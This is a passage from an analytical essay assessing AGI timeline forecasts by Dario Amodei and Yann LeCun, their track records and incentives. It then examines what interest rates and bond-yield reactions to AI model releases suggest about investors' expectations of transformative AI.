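His company, Anthropic, was less careful. Its March 2025 submission to the American government, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, predicted that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By the middle of 2027 it will be clear whether that forecast was right. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Over fifteen months, his earliest date had slipped by about a year.

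Amodei cites as evidence the steady gains from larger models and a loop in which AI that is good at programming and research helps build its successor. Outsiders can check much of the first claim, but they could check little of the second until METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. METR found that progress had sped up considerably, which supports Amodei's description of the loop but not the date he forecasts. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no area of its AI research in which Claude worked fully on its own, so its systems did not yet meet his definition.

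His record on settled questions is mixed. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years, an hour's conversation with an AI might seem like talking to a generally well-educated person. Many users would probably say this came true, though he did not specify who would judge. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. He later said this had come true at Anthropic, but in 2026 the company put AI's share of its code at just over 80%. The rise was impressive, but he expected it too soon, and one AI company's figure is weak evidence about programmers in general.

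Dario Amodei's financial stake in his forecast is as large as anyone's, since investors are being asked to value Anthropic at around $2 trillion. Anthropic's official forecast and those of its employees should not count as independent support for his, because they draw on the same information and many of the employees also own shares in the company.

On the fifth step, his forecast is fairly easy to test. If AI does a growing share of AI research through 2027 but new models improve no faster than before, his main mechanism will have failed. His forecast would be more useful to readers if he gave a probability for a specific year. Until he does, it is decent evidence that a well-informed person considers powerful AI possible very soon, and much weaker evidence that it is likely.

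### LeCun: "several years if not a decade"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is one of the most prominent critics of the idea that language models will lead to AGI. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", which means by about 2034, though he has also said it could take much longer. His forecast is short by the definition used here, and its main range is earlier than the dates AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023 (2047) and 2024 (2042). He gave no probability, and "human-level" is vaguer than Amodei's definition.

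LeCun and Amodei thus disagree more about the method than the date. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict the next word has no model of the physical world and cannot plan, so making it larger will not be enough. He proposes systems that learn abstract descriptions of the world from observation, including video. His argument appears in published papers, so other researchers can examine it more easily than claims based on a company's private data. It is much harder to check whether his alternative will work, because nobody has yet built a human-level system of either kind.

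His record is mixed too. In 2016 he told a major AI conference that intelligent machines would have to do most of their learning from data without human labels. Language models went on to learn mainly this way, though many of his colleagues had focused more on other methods. But in January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. That mistake counts against him more than an ordinary one would, because he chose the example to illustrate the limit his scepticism depends on.

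Until late 2025 Yann LeCun worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so his criticism of them went against his employer's interest and deserved extra weight. He then left to start a company based on his own approach, and that company will be worth more if investors believe that language models are a dead end. His current statements therefore deserve less weight, as Amodei's do, although he held the same view before he had a company to promote. Other sceptics, such as Gary Marcus, share some of his objections. Marcus came to them from psychology, so the two are more independent than colleagues at one company would be.

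LeCun does worst on the fifth step. Companies now combine language models with search, memory and other tools, so if such a system reached human level, he could say it was no longer just a language model. He might even be right, but a prediction about "language models alone" is little help in forecasting what the companies will achieve. Marcus has done better by making a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

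The same procedure therefore lowers the weight given to both Amodei's and LeCun's forecasts. Neither has named a year by which he thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, both missed an important short-range prediction, and both run companies that would profit if people believed them. Each deserves more trust on narrower questions. Amodei is well placed to say what Anthropic's next models will do, and LeCun to say what is hard about learning from video.

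### Interest rates as an outside check

Bond investors have no particular loyalty to AI companies or to their critics, and they lose money when they misjudge the future. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that interest rates would be much higher if these investors expected AI to transform the world soon. They use a standard rule from economics:

r = ρ + θg

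Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and it includes the chance that they will die before they can enjoy them. The expected growth rate of consumption is g, and θ measures how much people dislike consuming far more in one period than in another.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. If everyone expects this, fewer people lend and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Expecting extinction has a similar effect through ρ, because people have less reason to save for years they don't expect to see. Real rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause either rapid growth or extinction.

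At the end of 2022, the real rate on American government bonds was only 1.6% at both ten and thirty years. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the possibility of transformative AI within ten years and probably did not expect it within thirty to fifty. Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence that higher expected growth has been associated with higher long-term real rates. It also explains that share prices are a less useful signal because hopes of rapid growth can raise or lower them, depending on how far higher interest rates reduce the value of future profits, while fears of extinction would lower them.

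The jump from 3% to 11% assumes that everyone is certain of the faster growth. Suppose instead that investors see a probability *p* that AI will make repayment almost worthless to them before a bond matures in *T* years, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. The bond is then worth only about 1 − p of its usual price, and its yearly rate rises by roughly

−ln(1 − p) / T

| Probability of transformative AI before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
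|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Ten-year bonds are a good test of whether investors think transformative AI is likely within ten years, and in 2022 investors clearly did not think so. Thirty-year bonds are a much weaker test, because the simple rule gives a real rate of 3% in ordinary times, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.4-point error is as large as the effect of a one-in-three chance of transformative AI within thirty years.

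Some sceptics have read too much into interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years. A one-year rate reflects what people expect over the next year, so somebody certain that AGI would arrive in 2035 would have had no reason to demand a higher rate on a loan due in 2024.

The argument also depends on AI causing either growth of around 30% a year or human extinction. Many forecasters would count AI that did most office work and raised growth from 2% to 4% as AGI, but under the rule it would raise the real rate by only two percentage points.

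### Can anyone profit from the bet?

Markets collect information because people who know something can make money from it. Critics of the interest-rate argument reply that this incentive fails for transformative AI. An investor who expects it could bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other people come to agree while money still matters. If others agree too late, the investor will be dead or too rich to care about the winnings. Anyone who might buy the bet from the investor would face the same problem.

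The investor could still act on the belief by saving less and spending more. But even a billionaire cannot spend enough to move the world's interest rates. That would take a change in behaviour by roughly tens of millions of savers. If the critics are right, interest rates reflect the views of well-off households more than the judgement of the best-informed traders.

This reply is strong against anyone who treats low interest rates as proof that AGI is far away, but it is weaker if the change comes gradually. Rates could begin to rise years before the transformation as more people noticed it coming, and an early investor could then sell at a profit and still have time to enjoy the money. A believer can also borrow at a low fixed rate today and spend the loan without waiting for others to agree, though banks limit how much they will lend to someone who is relying on a prediction.

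Investors who expect rapid progress have had the easier option of buying shares in AI companies and chip-makers, and many have made a great deal of money this way. This shows that investors can profit from believing in AI's commercial success, but those shares could rise just as much if AI became very profitable and fell well short of AGI. The gap between the stock and bond markets has lasted. In the March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin, one of the economists who made the original argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates.

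A more basic problem with the rule may be that AGI could lower interest rates instead of raising them. The economist Caleb Maresca (2025) found in one model that belief in transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. But in his 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The rule treats everyone as a single average person, but AI could enrich company owners while threatening workers' incomes. Workers who feared for their jobs would save more and want safe bonds, which would push rates down. If economists can't agree on whether AGI would raise or lower rates, a low rate is weak evidence either way.

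### Bond yields when new models appear

Researchers can also study how the bond market reacts to news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American government bonds around the releases of major AI models. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple rule, they should have risen if investors took each new model as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

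Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a fall this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For a 30-day window the figure was 13%, which is not statistically significant. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier rather than later.

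Andrews and Farboodi see this as a sign that investors may take transformative AI seriously, but they are cautious about inferring what investors expect from it. Under the simple model, each release would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by about three points, so investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 3%. That implies a 60% chance of utopia or extinction over thirty years, and it is hard to believe that bond investors expected this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider other explanations, such as AI shifting wealth towards people who save more, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer.

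Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, which anyone can download and modify, and 24 that companies kept private. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the private releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. Together, the releases had almost no effect. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, a distinction that mattered in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

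Both kinds of model use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one should make AGI seem closer and the other further away. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when AGI will arrive, or the pattern may be a coincidence in a small sample with many overlapping events. A fall in bond yields after a new model appears is no reason to change an AGI forecast until someone repeats these results on releases that neither study used.
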